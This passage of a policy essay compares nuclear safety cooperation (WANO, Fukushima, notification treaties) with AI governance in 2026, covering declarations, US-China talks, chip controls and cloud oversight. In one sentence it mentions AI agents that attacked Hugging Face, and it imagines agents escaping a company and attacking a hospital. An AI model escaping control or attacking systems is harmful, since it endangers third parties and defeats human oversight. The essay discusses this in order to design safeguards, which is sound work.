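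Several of WANO's choices made it easier for operators from both blocs to join. Its members were the companies and agencies that ran reactors, so governments did not have to settle their other disputes first. It set up regional centers in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with only a small coordinating office in London, so no operator had to answer to a headquarters in a rival's capital. It also kept its reports confidential. Engineers from the two sides began by visiting each other's plants and sharing accounts of what had gone wrong. Formal peer reviews, modeled on INPO's, started only in the 1990s. Today essentially every operator of a commercial reactor belongs, including those in China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

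WANO could not fine an operator, close a plant or publish a bad review. In its early years reviews were voluntary, and some plants did not have their first for more than a decade. Governments had to deal with the reactors that were dangerous by design. The European Union, for example, required Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia to close older Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership. Lithuania shut the last reactor at Ignalina at the end of 2009.

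Fukushima exposed WANO's limits in March 2011. WANO's reviewers looked mainly at how well people ran a plant, not at whether its design could survive a flood. An earthquake cut the Japanese plant's outside power, and a tsunami of about 14 meters then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner and a WANO member, had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 meters, but the company had not built defenses against one.

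Japan's regulator had failed as well. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary investigation blamed collusion between the company, the regulator and the government. Peer review therefore lacked the support of a strong regulator, which INPO had at Peach Bottom. As at Davis-Besse, the inspectors improved their methods only after the accident. That October WANO's members agreed to review plants more often, at least every four years, and to examine emergency plans, severe accidents and some aspects of design.

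This precedent is encouraging for membership, because Soviet and American operators could inspect one another in the early 1990s despite their governments' rivalry. But a visiting engineer learned little at a power station that would help win customers or a war. An American engineer inside Moonshot, or a Chinese engineer inside Anthropic, could learn a great deal, and the dispute over distillation makes either visit harder to imagine. Neutral inspectors might eventually be acceptable, but exchanging incident reports is a more realistic way to start. WANO's members also did this before they formally reviewed one another.

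### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have moved faster than the AI companies, but the most important governments have not taken part. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

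The United States and China did not sign the call for AI rules, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). This is roughly the reverse of WANO, which began with the reactor operators, and governments followed. The signatories have so far only asked for rules, but they do have some power, since a company that wants to sell in Germany, Canada and Singapore has to obey their laws. The EU used that kind of leverage to get reactors closed.

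On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included Mistral and Hugging Face, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so open-weight developers were represented, which they are not in SAFA. The signatories acknowledge the danger of abliteration and want to address it without losing the benefits of open weights. Developers also promise ways to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google or Meta.

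The United States and China have also held bilateral talks on AI. In its September statement rejecting the distillation charges, China's commerce ministry said the two heads of state had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI. After a summit that month, the US announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China, in its account, stressed keeping AI under human control.

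The incident channel could be the most useful part. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American officials would need to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Governments agreed on a treaty for early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after Chernobyl, and both superpowers signed it. The treaty specifies what a country must report, including the time, place and nature of a release of radiation. An AI channel needs similar requirements, or each government will decide for itself which embarrassing events to report.

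### Chips and cloud computing

Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in data centers that can use as much power as a city. So until its release, a frontier model has something like a reactor site. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration of suppliers to restrict sales of the best chips to China.

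Such controls can slow a developer that refuses to cooperate, but they become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability fell about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years (10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>2</sup>). Distillation further reduces the computing needed. A company can also rent restricted chips in another country, smuggle them or buy Chinese ones, which are improving.

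Chip controls do much less to restrict the use of a model that is already public. Eight Nvidia H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. They fit in a single server, which anyone can rent for tens of dollars an hour. No plausible chip control would stop a criminal group from getting one server. Running thousands of agents at once would take many more servers, and a cloud company might notice a customer using that many.

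Cloud companies could therefore do some of a site inspector's work. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a powerful model. Providers can see how many chips a customer uses and can switch them off, which is the closest thing in AI to closing a reactor. But they can't easily tell what the customer is computing, and a rule that let them look would worry businesses that keep private data in the cloud. The rule also wouldn't cover a developer with its own data center.

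Chip controls also make diplomacy harder. China's commerce ministry described the distillation charges as part of an American attempt to keep a monopoly on computing power, and Chinese developers will be reluctant to accept scrutiny from a country that is trying to hold them back. Nuclear diplomacy offers a more promising model for using scarce supplies. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accepted international inspections partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies could similarly offer chips and cloud access to developers that accept independent testing and report incidents. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, he asked for a quarter of the revenue but could have asked for safety tests instead.
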